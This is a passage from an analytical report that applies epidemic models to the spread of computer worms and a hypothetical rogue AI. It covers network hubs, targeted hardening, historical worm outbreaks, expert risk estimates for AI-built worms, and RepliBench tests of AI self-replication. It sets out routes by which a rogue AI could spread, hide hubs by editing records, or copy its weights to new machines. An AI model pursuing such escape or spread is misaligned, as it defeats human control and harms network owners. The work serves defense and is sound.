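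The first row shows how a single hub can keep an infection going. At an rL of 0.01, the hub infects about 100 of its 10,000 neighbours before somebody cleans it. Each of those neighbours has roughly a 1% chance of infecting the hub again, so together they reinfect it about once on average. In general, a hub of degree d reaches this point when rL is 1/√d. The SIR model has no such loop because a hub cannot catch the infection again once somebody has both cleaned and repaired it.

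*Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions have critical value 0* (Chatterjee and Durrett, 2009) proved that the SIS threshold is zero even when γ is greater than 3. Physicists had believed it was above zero in that range, as it is in the SIR model. A large enough network contains some hubs that can keep themselves infected through this loop, and these reinfect one another when one recovers. If every host starts out infected, the infection lasts for a time that grows almost exponentially with the number of hosts.

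The infected share is again small at low spreading rates, since it falls faster than the square of rL. Even so, the theorem gives defenders a strong reason to repair hubs when they clean them, because if γ is above 3, lasting repairs restore a threshold that cleaning alone would not provide.

### How far the vanishing threshold applies

Real networks are finite, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that a finite scale-free network has a threshold above zero. The threshold can fall slowly toward zero as the network grows. The next table illustrates this for networks with a γ of 3, a minimum degree of 3 and a mean degree of 6, assuming that the largest hub's degree grows with the square root of the number of hosts.

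| Hosts | Percolation threshold | R at T = 0.1 | Critical coverage, random hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.078 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 1 million | 0.051 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 1 billion | 0.033 | 3.0 | 67% |

The hubs greatly increase R, which would be 0.5 if every host had 6 connections. But even with a billion hosts, random hardening would have to reach only two thirds of them. A lower exponent would make the threshold fall faster.

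Limiting the largest degrees also raises the threshold. Newman (2002), in *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks*, considers a scale-free network with a γ of 3 in which degrees above about 100 become rare. This affects only 1.3% of hosts but raises the threshold from zero to 0.52. The network averages little more than one connection per host, so a similar limit on a denser network would produce a much lower threshold.

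Clustering, the tendency of a host's neighbours to connect to one another, can slow an outbreak because many infection attempts reach hosts that are already infected. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a model by Eguíluz and Klemm in which a highly clustered scale-free network has a threshold of 1/(⟨d⟩ − 1). For a mean degree of 6 that is 0.2, the same as if every host had 6 connections, so the hubs don't lower the threshold. Clustering in real networks may not help that much. The internet operators' networks have a threshold of only 0.013, based on an eigenvalue calculated from their actual connections, including any clusters.

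A more basic objection is that many networks may not be scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets. Only 4% met their strictest criteria for scale-free structure, and 49% showed no evidence of it. A log-normal distribution, which is also very uneven but has fewer extreme hubs, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases. Technological networks came closer to the theory than most, with 28% showing strong evidence of scale-free structure and 8% showing none.

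Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, a reply to an earlier version of that study, that real data never follow a pure power law. They require only that the degree distribution approach a power law at high degrees, and 49% of the undirected networks they tested meet that definition. But they include networks with exponents up to 5, and the SIR threshold vanishes only for exponents up to 3. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares networks with smaller random samples of themselves and finds that many change with size as a scale-free network should.

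A small error in the estimated exponent can change whether a model predicts a threshold. Newman's 2002 paper uses a survey of sexual partners in which the exponent γ was about 3.2, give or take 0.3. At 3.2 the threshold is 0.363, but below 3 it is zero. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) examined 3,440 degree distributions and found that a minor choice in the fitting method could move 9.9% of them from one side of 3 to the other. The fitted exponents were about 2.5 for the Enron email network and 2.1 for a map of internet operators' networks, both below 3.

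Defenders can mostly avoid this dispute, because the percolation formula uses ⟨d²⟩ for their own network, and a log-normal network with large hubs can also have a very low threshold. Broido and Clauset themselves accept that scale-free models can be useful for locating epidemic thresholds in networks that are very uneven but not scale-free. The exponent matters mainly for predicting how the threshold will change as a network grows.

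### Which network a rogue AI would use

Maps of internet operators' networks are among the best data available, but they show how traffic travels, not who can infect whom. A message can pass through a busy router without infecting it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that email viruses spread over connections much like the internet's own. In a footnote, they gave the network of friends willing to swap infected floppy disks as a more suitable example for older viruses.

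The relevant connections depend on how a program finds its targets. *Biological Aspects of Computer Virology* (Vlachos, Spinellis and Androutsellis-Theotokis, 2009) lists several methods that worms have used or could use, including trying random addresses and following the connections of machines they have already infected. A program that can try any internet address, as scanning worms did, spreads through an almost fully connected population. Every host then has nearly the same very high degree, T for any particular pair is tiny, and the percolation formula gives the same R as even mixing. Hubs therefore make little difference to its spread, and the simple critical coverage of 1 − 1/R0 applies.

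On other routes, some systems connect to far more machines than most do. An administrator's login may work on thousands of machines, an update server may send software to every customer of a company, and a file server may exchange data with most computers in an office. The Enron archive shows that email has hubs too. A rogue AI that spreads by these routes could have a high R even if each ordinary computer gives access to only a few others.

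The direction of connections also matters. *The structure and function of complex networks* notes that computer viruses, unlike most human diseases, usually spread over one-way connections. For example, one person may have another's email address but not vice versa. On a one-way network, infection tends to reach hosts with many incoming connections but leaves through outgoing ones, so R becomes T × ⟨incoming × outgoing⟩/⟨d⟩, where ⟨d⟩ is the mean number of outgoing connections. A hub therefore raises R strongly only if it has many incoming and many outgoing connections.

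Suppose the hubs in the earlier example are update servers. Each can still infect 300 hosts, but only 3 hosts can infect it. If ordinary hosts each have 3 outgoing connections and 6 incoming ones, the total number of connections is unchanged, but R at T = 0.1 falls from 15 to 0.45. An outbreak that began on an ordinary computer would probably die out before it reached a server. Update servers would still need strong protection, though, because an outbreak that began on one would infect about 30 hosts immediately. A file server is closer to the original example if many computers can both infect it and be infected by it.

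A rogue AI could also combine routes, using email to enter an office and a stolen login to move around inside it. Extra connections can lower the threshold but never raise it, so a calculation based on email alone could wrongly suggest that the AI's spread would die out.

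## Protecting the systems that spread most

If a few hubs cause most of the spread, hardening hosts at random wastes most of the effort. Targeted immunization hardens the best-connected hosts first. In the example network, where 99% of hosts have 3 connections and 1% have 300, this approach lowers the critical coverage from 93% to about 1%.

### Hardening the hubs first

Infection in this network can pass to an ordinary host or to a hub, and the percolation formula splits R into a part for each. At a transmissibility of 0.1:

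- About 49.7% of connections lead to an ordinary host, which has 2 onward connections. These contribute 0.1 × 0.497 × 2, or about 0.1.
- The other 50.3% lead to a hub, which has 299 onward connections. These contribute 0.1 × 0.503 × 299, or about 15.

Hardening every hub removes the hubs' contribution, so R falls from about 15 to about 0.1. If a share h of the hubs stays unhardened, then

R = 0.1 + 15h

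and R reaches 1 when h is 6%. Defenders therefore need to harden 94% of the hubs, or 0.94% of all hosts. In a network of a million hosts that is 9,400 machines, compared with 934,000 if they choose at random.

Hardening that is only 90% effective would not stop the spread, though. Even with every hub covered, R is about 1.6, because a tenth of the hubs' contribution remains. Hardening all the ordinary hosts as well would lower R only to 1.5, since infection can pass directly from one hub to another.

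### Simulations on larger networks

In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared random and targeted immunization on simulated networks of 10,000 to a million hosts, with an average of 6 connections each. They used the SIS model, with an infection rate of 0.25 per connection per infected lifetime.

In a network where all hosts had similar numbers of connections, the infection died out once about 38.5% of hosts were immune, and immunizing the best-connected hosts first made no difference. In a scale-free network, random immunization reduced the infection only slowly. The model's formulas imply that in such a network of a million hosts, about 81% would have to be immune for the infection to die out. Immunizing the best-connected hosts first lowered that threshold to about 16%.

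That is a large reduction, but their approximate formula for targeted immunization gives only 7% for the same case. Defenders who relied on the formula would harden fewer than half the necessary hosts.

They also ran the simulation on a real map of 6,313 points on the internet. Immunizing a random 25% of the points reduced the infection by less than half, while immunizing a very small share, chosen for having the most connections, eliminated it. They concluded that securing the internet would take a global organisation to protect a small set of important routers and domains, but admitted it was hard to see how such an organisation would operate.

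Targeting hubs helps less if they cannot use all their connections at once. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* compares the standard model with one in which every infected host can contact the same limited number of others at each step, however many connections it has. Immunizing the best-connected 0.1% of hosts slowed the epidemic sharply in the standard model but had little effect in the second.

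Instead of protecting hubs in advance, defenders can follow the infection and protect the neighbours of infected hosts, as health officials do in contact tracing. Science News reported in 2007 that Jennifer Chayes, a mathematician then at Microsoft Research, had compared the two strategies by modelling a worm that kept finding new weaknesses. Contact tracing reduced the risk of an epidemic, but eliminating the risk would have required an impractical number of patches. Patching the best-connected systems first required far fewer patches than patching at random, and Chayes proved that for many kinds of network no other strategy could do much better.

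*Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) describes a similar result for the speed of recovery. Contact tracing works while few hosts are infected, but after that, treating hosts in proportion to their degree works better. Faster cleaning of hubs can therefore make up for imperfect hardening. In the example network, cleaning unhardened hubs about 18 times as fast would by itself bring R down to 1.

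### Finding hubs without a map

Targeted immunization requires defenders to know which hosts are hubs. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* calls it hardly feasible in practice because people usually know only part of the network.

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunization, which doesn't require a map of the network, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003). Defenders pick a host at random, pick one of its neighbours at random, and harden the neighbour. The neighbour is more likely than the first host to be a hub because hubs have more connections, which is also why infection reaches them early.

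In the example, hubs are 1% of hosts but are at the end of 3/5.97 of all connections, so the method finds a hub about half the time. Suppose defenders do this for a number of hosts equal to a share p of the network.

1. Each hub comes up 300p/5.97, or about 50p, times on average.
2. The probability that a given hub never comes up is exp(−50p).
3. This has to fall to 6%, which happens when p is about 5.6%.
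4. By then defenders have hardened 94% of the hubs and about 2.8% of the ordinary hosts, which is 3.7% of all hosts.

Many of the picks are wasted on hubs that defenders have already hardened. Even so, coverage is only about four times what it would be with a complete map.

The method reduces the required coverage less in networks with a smoother range of degrees. For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that it lowers the critical coverage from nearly 100% to about 25%, assuming that infection crosses every connection. They also suggest hardening only hosts that at least two others have named, which lowers the critical coverage further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) presents another method that uses only local information and performs almost as well as full targeting.

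In *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020) studied a different shortcut, in which defenders look at a few random hosts at a time and harden the one with the most connections. On random networks without extreme hubs, looking at about 10 hosts at a time worked nearly as well as knowing the whole network. Scale-free networks required somewhat larger groups.

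Their formula gives a less encouraging result for the example, because hubs are so rare that a group of 10 usually contains none. The table compares the methods at a transmissibility of 0.1.

| Method | Critical coverage in the example |
|---|---|
| Random hosts | 93% |
| Best-connected of 10 random hosts | 25% |
| Random neighbour of a random host | 3.7% |
| Best-connected of 100 random hosts | 3.3% |
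| Hubs first, with a complete map | 0.94% |

For computers, defenders could pick a machine at random, check which others can log in to it or send it software, and choose one of those to protect. A machine's chance of being chosen this way is proportional to how many others it can infect. Choosing instead from the machines that the first one could infect may miss an update server.

Cohen and colleagues expect their method to be harder to manipulate than one that asks people how many contacts they have, because it relies on what others report. They recommend adding some randomness as a further safeguard. A rogue AI that could edit connection records would be a more serious problem, since it could hide the hubs it would spread through.

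### Superspreading

Hosts can also differ in how many others they infect for reasons that don't appear in a map of their connections. Superspreading is a pattern in which a few infected hosts cause most new infections, whatever the reason. The standard mathematical treatment is Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), which followed the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a respiratory disease.

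In their model, each infected host has its own expected number of new infections. These numbers average R across hosts and follow a gamma distribution with variance R²/k, where k is the dispersion parameter. When k is small, a few hosts have very high expected numbers and most have numbers close to zero. Chance adds further variation, so the actual number of new infections per host has variance R + R²/k.

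The probability q that an outbreak from one case dies out then satisfies

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

At k = 1 the solution is q = 1/R, the same as for hosts with a constant chance of removal. The next table gives the results for R = 3, including those for k = 0.16, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' estimate for SARS.

| k | First case infects nobody | Outbreak dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (all hosts alike) | 5% | 6% |
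| 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.16 | 62% | 76% |

Superspreading makes large outbreaks rarer, but the ones that occur grow faster. The average number of infections in each round doesn't depend on k, so if fewer outbreaks survive, those that survive must be larger on average. At an R of 3, surviving outbreaks are about 2.8 times as large at the same stage with a k of 0.16 as with a k of 1.

A run of failed outbreaks is therefore even weaker evidence that R is below 1. With R at 3 and k at 0.16, ten independent introductions would all die out about 7% of the time.

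Superspreading can also produce an alarming cluster when R is well below 1. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* estimates an R of 0.43 and a k of 0.04 from 67 outbreaks of a virus that passes from animals to people. With those values, about 91% of cases infect nobody, but an occasional case infects many.

Defenders can exploit this unevenness even if they can't identify the superspreaders. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that stopping some individuals from infecting anybody works better than making everyone slightly less infectious. Suppose R is 3, k is 0.16, and defenders can halve R. An outbreak starting from one host survives about 10% of the time if they halve every host's infectiousness, but only about 5% of the time if they completely stop a random half of hosts from infecting others.

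Identifying superspreaders in advance would be better still. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10% of early COVID-19 cases may have caused 80% of transmission. But Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that no obvious features would have identified SARS superspreaders beforehand.

How well targeting works therefore depends on the cause of superspreading. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* distinguishes people who have many contacts, and so are more likely to both catch and spread an infection, from people whose bodies make them unusually infectious. Acquaintance immunization helps find only the first group. For a rogue AI, the equivalent of an unusually infectious person might be a copy that lands on a computer with exceptional processing power or stored passwords. Defenders could look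 for such computers, but counting connections would not reveal them.

### Likely hubs in computing

Several kinds of system are built to reach many computers, which makes them natural candidates for early hardening.

| System | Purpose | What a takeover could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Checks logins for many services | Services that trust those logins |
| Software package registry | Distributes code that programmers reuse | Computers that install the code |
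| Remote-management tool | Lets staff control many computers at once | Every computer it manages |
| Cloud control system | Creates and configures rented servers | The servers in each account it controls |
| Model repository | Distributes AI models and related code | Computers that download and run them |

These systems differ in how many others can reach them. An identity provider may have few ways in, so defenders can concentrate on those. Package registries are more exposed, because many of the programmers who install packages also publish them. If one programmer's computer is infected, the infection can spread to the packages they publish and then to everyone who installs them.

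Dependence on a few packages can be extreme. *What About Our Bug?* (2025) reports that 72% of packages on *npm*, the main registry for the programming language JavaScript, relied on at least one other in 2019, and that by 2023 more than 850,000 directly depended on the same package. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites research by Zimmermann and colleagues that found much of npm's risk concentrated in a small set of maintainers, the people who look after packages. Those maintainers' accounts are also hubs, and there are far fewer of them than packages.

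### The ChainDrop worm

On 4 August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm from the account of one maintainer, whose packages included a data-storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 11 infected packages from that maintainer and then 433 from other publishers in less than four hours. Likhith reported 2,212 infected versions of these packages, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the figure at over 1,300.

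Of the 433 packages infected later, 293 (68%) belonged to three publishing groups. Microsoft explains that one stolen publishing identity could infect every package it controlled. Protecting the three groups' publishing rights could therefore have prevented about two thirds of the later infections, if those packages could not have been infected another way.

These figures aren't enough to calculate R or k. Packages carry the infection, but the hosts are the computers and organisations that install or publish them, and nobody has published a full record of which infected which. Download counts are a poor substitute. The infected version of the storage library was the default for about 100 minutes, a period in which the library would normally be downloaded about 1.5 million times. But the number of infected computers could be far lower, because many projects stay on an older version and automated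 systems download the same package repeatedly.

ChainDrop was one of a series of worms. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a related worm had infected at least 187 npm packages in September 2025, including, briefly, some from the security company CrowdStrike. A second wave that November reached 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). By October 2026, Trent described such worms as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026).

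The registry also helped to stop ChainDrop. The first public alarm came 43 minutes after the first infected release, and npm began removing packages about 20 minutes later. Removing a package from the registry stops new downloads everywhere at once, which would be impossible if programmers passed copies directly to each other. But at least two infected packages were still available that evening, and removing a package did not clean the computers that had already installed it.

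### Where hub protection can fail

A list of hubs can go out of date quickly. AI agents now find many of their tools through a registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. *Same Name, Different Server* notes that this registry is younger than npm and similar registries were when researchers first measured them. The registry also keeps no version history for the descriptions that tell agents what a tool does, so changes to them are harder to notice.

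Even a small number of new hubs can matter. Suppose defenders have hardened all 10,000 hubs in a million-host version of the example. If 620 unhardened hubs with 300 connections each then join, R rises from 0.1 back to 1, even though the new hubs are only 0.06% of the network and barely change total coverage. Defenders would need to check continually for hosts whose degree is rising, or require hardening before a system may connect to many others.

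Hubs also attract more attacks than ordinary hosts. Trend Micro reported that packages hijacked in September 2025 had more than 2.6 billion combined weekly downloads. A defence that stops 95% of ordinary attacks may stop a smaller share of attacks on a hub, because attackers have more reason to keep trying. Hubs in the example need defences that are at least 94% effective, so even a small drop could restore an epidemic. Hubs of the same kind may also run the same software, so one newly discovered flaw could expose many of them at once.

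An attacker who can choose where to start will prefer a hub. In the example, if every hub is hardened, an outbreak that starts on an ordinary host infects 1.2 hosts on average. If hardening has failed on one hub and the outbreak starts there, it infects about 18, counting the hub. The outbreak still ends because R is far below 1, but it infects 15 times as many hosts.

A single failure is more serious when there are fewer hubs. The example has thousands of hubs, so no single one has much effect on R. But a real company might have one management server with access to all of its 10,000 computers. At a transmissibility of 0.1, a rogue AI that took over that server would directly infect about 1,000 computers, even if none of them could infect any others. Splitting the work among ten servers, each with access to 1,000 computers, would reduce that to about 100 if the servers could not infect one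 another.

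## What computer worms before AI showed

Researchers have tested epidemic models on computer viruses since about 1990, treating computers as the hosts. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published one of the first such models in 1991, and Vlachos and colleagues call Kephart the founder of computer epidemiology.

In Chakrabarti and colleagues' SIS model, each infected computer can infect ⟨d⟩ others on average, at a rate r along each connection. If a computer stays infected for an average time L, R0 is r × ⟨d⟩ × L, and the virus dies out if rL is below 1/⟨d⟩.

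The threshold helped explain why most viruses were rare. IBM recorded every virus incident among several hundred thousand business PCs for six years. White, Kephart and Chess report in *Computer Viruses* (1995) that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses ever appeared in those incidents, and that ten viruses caused two thirds of recent ones. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity partly to many viruses being below the threshold, because people removed them faster than they spread. A virus can also be rare because its author released few copies or because the first few happened to die out.

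Changes in computers could push a virus below the threshold even if its code stayed the same. The Brain virus of 1987 spread when people started their PCs from floppy disks, and it declined once most PCs started from hard disks, which lowered r. Viruses that infected program files nearly disappeared after 1992. In *Fighting Computer Viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues say they think the cause was Windows 3.1, which shortened L because it crashed so often on infected machines that owners had to get rid of the virus, whether or not they knew they had one. White and colleagues found that antivirus software worked very well inside organisations, but that changes like these had more effect on which viruses were common worldwide.

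The simple model could not explain why some viruses persisted for years at very low levels. Kephart and colleagues tried to explain this by simulating people who shared software mostly within small groups. This slowed the spread and lowered the final level, but not by enough to match the data. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani later attributed the persistence to hubs.

### A formula for worms that try random addresses

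Floppy-disk viruses took months or years to become common. A worm that searches the internet for targets can spread without waiting for people to share anything. If it tries addresses at random, its R0 can be calculated from three quantities.

1. An infected computer tries σ addresses an hour for L hours, so it makes σL attempts in all.
2. If V of the A possible addresses belong to vulnerable computers, each attempt finds one with probability V/A.
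3. The average number of new infections is the product of the two:

R0 = σ × (V/A) × L

The internet's older addressing system, which most of these worms used, has about 4.3 billion addresses. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi show in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* that a worm is certain to die out if each infected computer makes no more attempts to infect others than the number of addresses divided by the number of vulnerable computers. That limit is 11,930 attempts for the Code Red worm of 2001, to which 360,000 computers were vulnerable, and 35,791 for the Slammer worm of 2003, to which 120,000 were vulnerable.

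The limit applies to the total number of attempts, so it is the same for slow worms and fast ones.

The formula also implies that random searching fails on IPv6, the newer addressing system, because it has so many addresses that V/A is practically zero. A worm there would need another way to find its targets.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the worm appeared on 12 July. The first version spread slowly because a programming error made every copy try the same list of addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted 359,104 computers infected in less than 14 hours.

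*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted an epidemic curve to the Code Red worm's attempts to infect computers at one site, and estimated that each infected computer initially infected about 1.8 others an hour. Staniford had reported the day after the outbreak, in *Re: CodeRed: the next generation* (2001), that data from three sites agreed with that rate.

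Suppose each computer stayed infected for 24 hours. Then R0 is 1.8 × 24, or about 43, and the critical coverage is 1 − 1/43, or about 98%. Owners would have had to patch all but about 8,300 of the 359,000 vulnerable computers before the worm arrived.

The 98% refers only to computers with the flaw. Almost every other machine was already immune because it didn't run the software, and only about one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. R0 was still 43 because each infected computer could make nearly a million attempts a day.

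### Checking the Code Red figures

Moore and colleagues measured about 11 attempts a second from each infected computer. The formula multiplies attempts per hour by the vulnerable share, which gives 11 × 3,600 × 359,104/4.3 billion, or about 3.3 new infections an hour per infected computer, nearly twice the fitted rate.

The speed of the outbreak fits the lower figure better. In Staniford and colleagues' model, new infections peak when half the vulnerable computers are infected. A rate of 1.8 an hour gives a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute, and a rate of 3.3 gives nearly 5,000. Moore and colleagues recorded a peak of just over 2,000, although a gap in their data began at about that time.

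The worm may have spread more slowly than its attempts imply, for at least two reasons. Many infected machines seem to have been office desktops that people switched off in the evening, so not all 359,000 were reachable at once. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, add that the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers. In their model, which includes this congestion and the owners' countermeasures, about 60% of vulnerable computers are infected by 19:00 UTC, compared with nearly all of them in Staniford and colleagues' curve.

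The 24-hour lifetime is less well supported than the infection rate. Staniford and colleagues' model doesn't include removal, so it gives no value for L. The outbreak doesn't provide one either, because Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC, and no computer spread the corrected version for more than about 14 hours that day. Without that instruction, L would have depended on when the owner restarted the computer. Restarting removed the worm but not the flaw, so a desktop might have stayed infected for a working day and then caught the worm again the next morning. A server that nobody restarted might have stayed infected for months.

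A 14-hour lifetime gives an R0 of 25 and a critical coverage of 96%. A 30-day lifetime gives an R0 of about 1,300 and a critical coverage of 99.9%. That increase of about four percentage points in coverage reduces the number of computers that can safely stay unpatched from about 14,000 to fewer than 300.

Code Red also provided a rough test of partial patching. A few infected computers set to the wrong date kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its program allowed it to spread again. This time Staniford and colleagues estimated 0.7 new infections an hour per infected computer, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. The worm's doubling time rose from about 23 minutes to an hour. But with the same assumed 24-hour lifetime, R was still about 17, and Moore and colleagues saw roughly 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the day.

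Moore and colleagues' surveys suggest that even fewer owners had patched. They tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses every day and found only about 32% patched just before the second outbreak, despite heavy publicity about its start date. Afterwards the figure rose to 64%. Some of the other computers may have been switched off or behind new filters, which would slow the worm without showing up as patches. On either estimate, patch coverage was far below 98%.

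### Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Later worms differed greatly in speed and persistence, but each exploited at least one flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

| Worm | Computers infected | Early doubling time | Time since patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,000 | 23 minutes | 23 days |
| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 6 months |
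| Conficker, from November 2008 | Several million | About 2 days, in January 2009 | 4 weeks |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 | No reliable estimate | 2 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | No reliable total | No reliable estimate | 3 months |

Slammer infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. An infected machine made roughly 4,000 infection attempts a second, so it passed Sellke and colleagues' limit of 35,791 attempts in about nine seconds. Without more patching, defenders would have had to clean each computer within that time, on average, to hold R at 1. Network operators blocked Slammer's traffic, but by then most vulnerable computers were already infected.

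Conficker spread far more slowly and lasted far longer. The doubling time in the table comes from the security company F-Secure, whose estimate of infected machines rose from 2.4 million to 8.9 million in four days. Patching did not fully protect computers, because later versions had other ways to infect them. In 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers cut the worm off from its creators, but this did not clean the infected machines. Hadi Asghari and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly a million were still infected and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

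WannaCry contained a kill switch. Each new copy checked a particular web address and stopped if it got a reply. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address while studying the worm, without knowing that this would trigger the switch. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, describe the switch as accidental and say it halted the attack after seven hours. In the model's terms, the switch cut the infectious period of most new copies almost to zero, without anyone having to find them.

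NotPetya spread mainly inside the networks of organisations it had already entered, rather than by searching the whole internet for targets. Its creators aimed it at Ukraine, but it also hit multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. NotPetya could infect even some patched machines, but it usually disabled a computer within about an hour, which limited how long that computer could infect others.

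Patching had not brought R below 1 before any of these outbreaks, but the sample is biased, since a worm that failed because most owners had patched would have attracted little attention. Halstead and Righetti do see signs that general security improvements have worked. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines, whereas states have carried out the recent major attacks.

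### The objection that computers have no herd immunity

Roger Grimes, a computer security specialist, rejects the comparison with vaccination in *There Is No Herd Immunity in the Digital World*. He argues that some owners never patch their machines, and that a single surviving copy of a worm will keep searching until it finds those machines. He says that computers infected with Code Red were still running about two decades later. A forgotten server can remain infectious for as long as it has power, whereas a person with measles recovers or dies within weeks.

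This describes a very large L. If a computer infected with Code Red stayed infected for a year, R0 would be about 16,000, and only 23 of the 359,000 vulnerable machines could safely stay unpatched. As L grows without limit, the critical coverage approaches 100%. Grimes is therefore right that patching alone cannot produce herd immunity if nobody removes the worm, but by the same formula, removing the worm can restore herd immunity.

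The next table illustrates this with Code Red's rate of 1.8 new infections an hour. The middle column assumes that no infected computer is ever cleaned. The last column gives the longest time computers can stay infected, on average, without R rising above 1.

| Coverage | Doubling time without removal | Longest L that holds R at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 50% | 46 minutes | 67 minutes |
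| 90% | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 98% | 19 hours | 28 hours |
| 99.9% | 16 days | 23 days |

Unless defenders find infected machines and clean or quarantine them, the worm keeps growing at every level of patch coverage in the table. But patching gives them more time to do this. At 50% coverage they have about an hour for each machine, too short for most human responses, while at 98% they have more than a day.

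The danger from a single surviving copy also depends on how many targets remain. At 11 random attempts a second, one copy of Code Red would take about 12 years, on average, to find one particular address, while at Slammer's speed it would take 12 days. Grimes warns that one copy quickly becomes a million infections, but this is true only while there are many vulnerable computers to find.

He also points out that an organisation can patch almost all its machines and still suffer a break-in through the one it missed. A human attacker who targets that organisation doesn't need a chain of infections to reach it, so herd immunity offers no protection. The same would be true of a rogue AI that singled out a particular target.

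### What AI could add to the risk from worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI helped people build them. They consider only worms that destroy, encrypt or corrupt data. They think the main bottleneck in building such a worm is the "elite exploit", a means of attack that works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. They and their survey respondents broadly agree that developing one is much harder than the other steps, in many cases at least ten times as hard.

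Halstead and Righetti's main historical evidence is that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya appeared soon after someone else had done the hardest work. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. Both worms were spreading within about two months. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage to around $100 billion.

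Cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records compared two scenarios in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. In one scenario, AI stops improving. In the other, access to the best AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

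Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk with a model based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm and the likely damage. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly.

- In the model, the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.
- In the direct estimates, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly triples.
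- The median expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These figures are conditional on the AI scenario. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They also stress that the sample was small and the damage figures are reliable only to within a factor of about ten. Respondents disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

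The estimates are in dollars, so they don't give R0 or the critical coverage. They also concern people who use AI to build worms, rather than an AI that spreads on its own initiative. But the bottleneck matters in both cases. No machine would be patched against an elite exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about, whereas every worm in the table above faced at least some patched machines. Defenders would have to rely on removing infections quickly and on protections that work without knowledge of the flaw, such as limits on which computers can connect to one another.

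The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders the AI model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Slammer infected computers whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier.

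## AI models that copy themselves from machine to machine

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry could take over only computers with the flaws their creators had chosen. A worm that carries an AI model can search each computer for whatever weakness it has. After breaking in, however, it must also set up a working model to direct the new copy, which can't attack anything without one. Researchers have now measured how often AI systems manage both steps, and the success rates give a rough epidemic threshold for this kind of worm, with computers as the hosts.

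### Single steps and the whole task

RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, provides an early baseline. In it, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running. They concluded that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The models were good at obtaining computing power and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI cautioned that a model that passed every task separately might still fail at the whole process.

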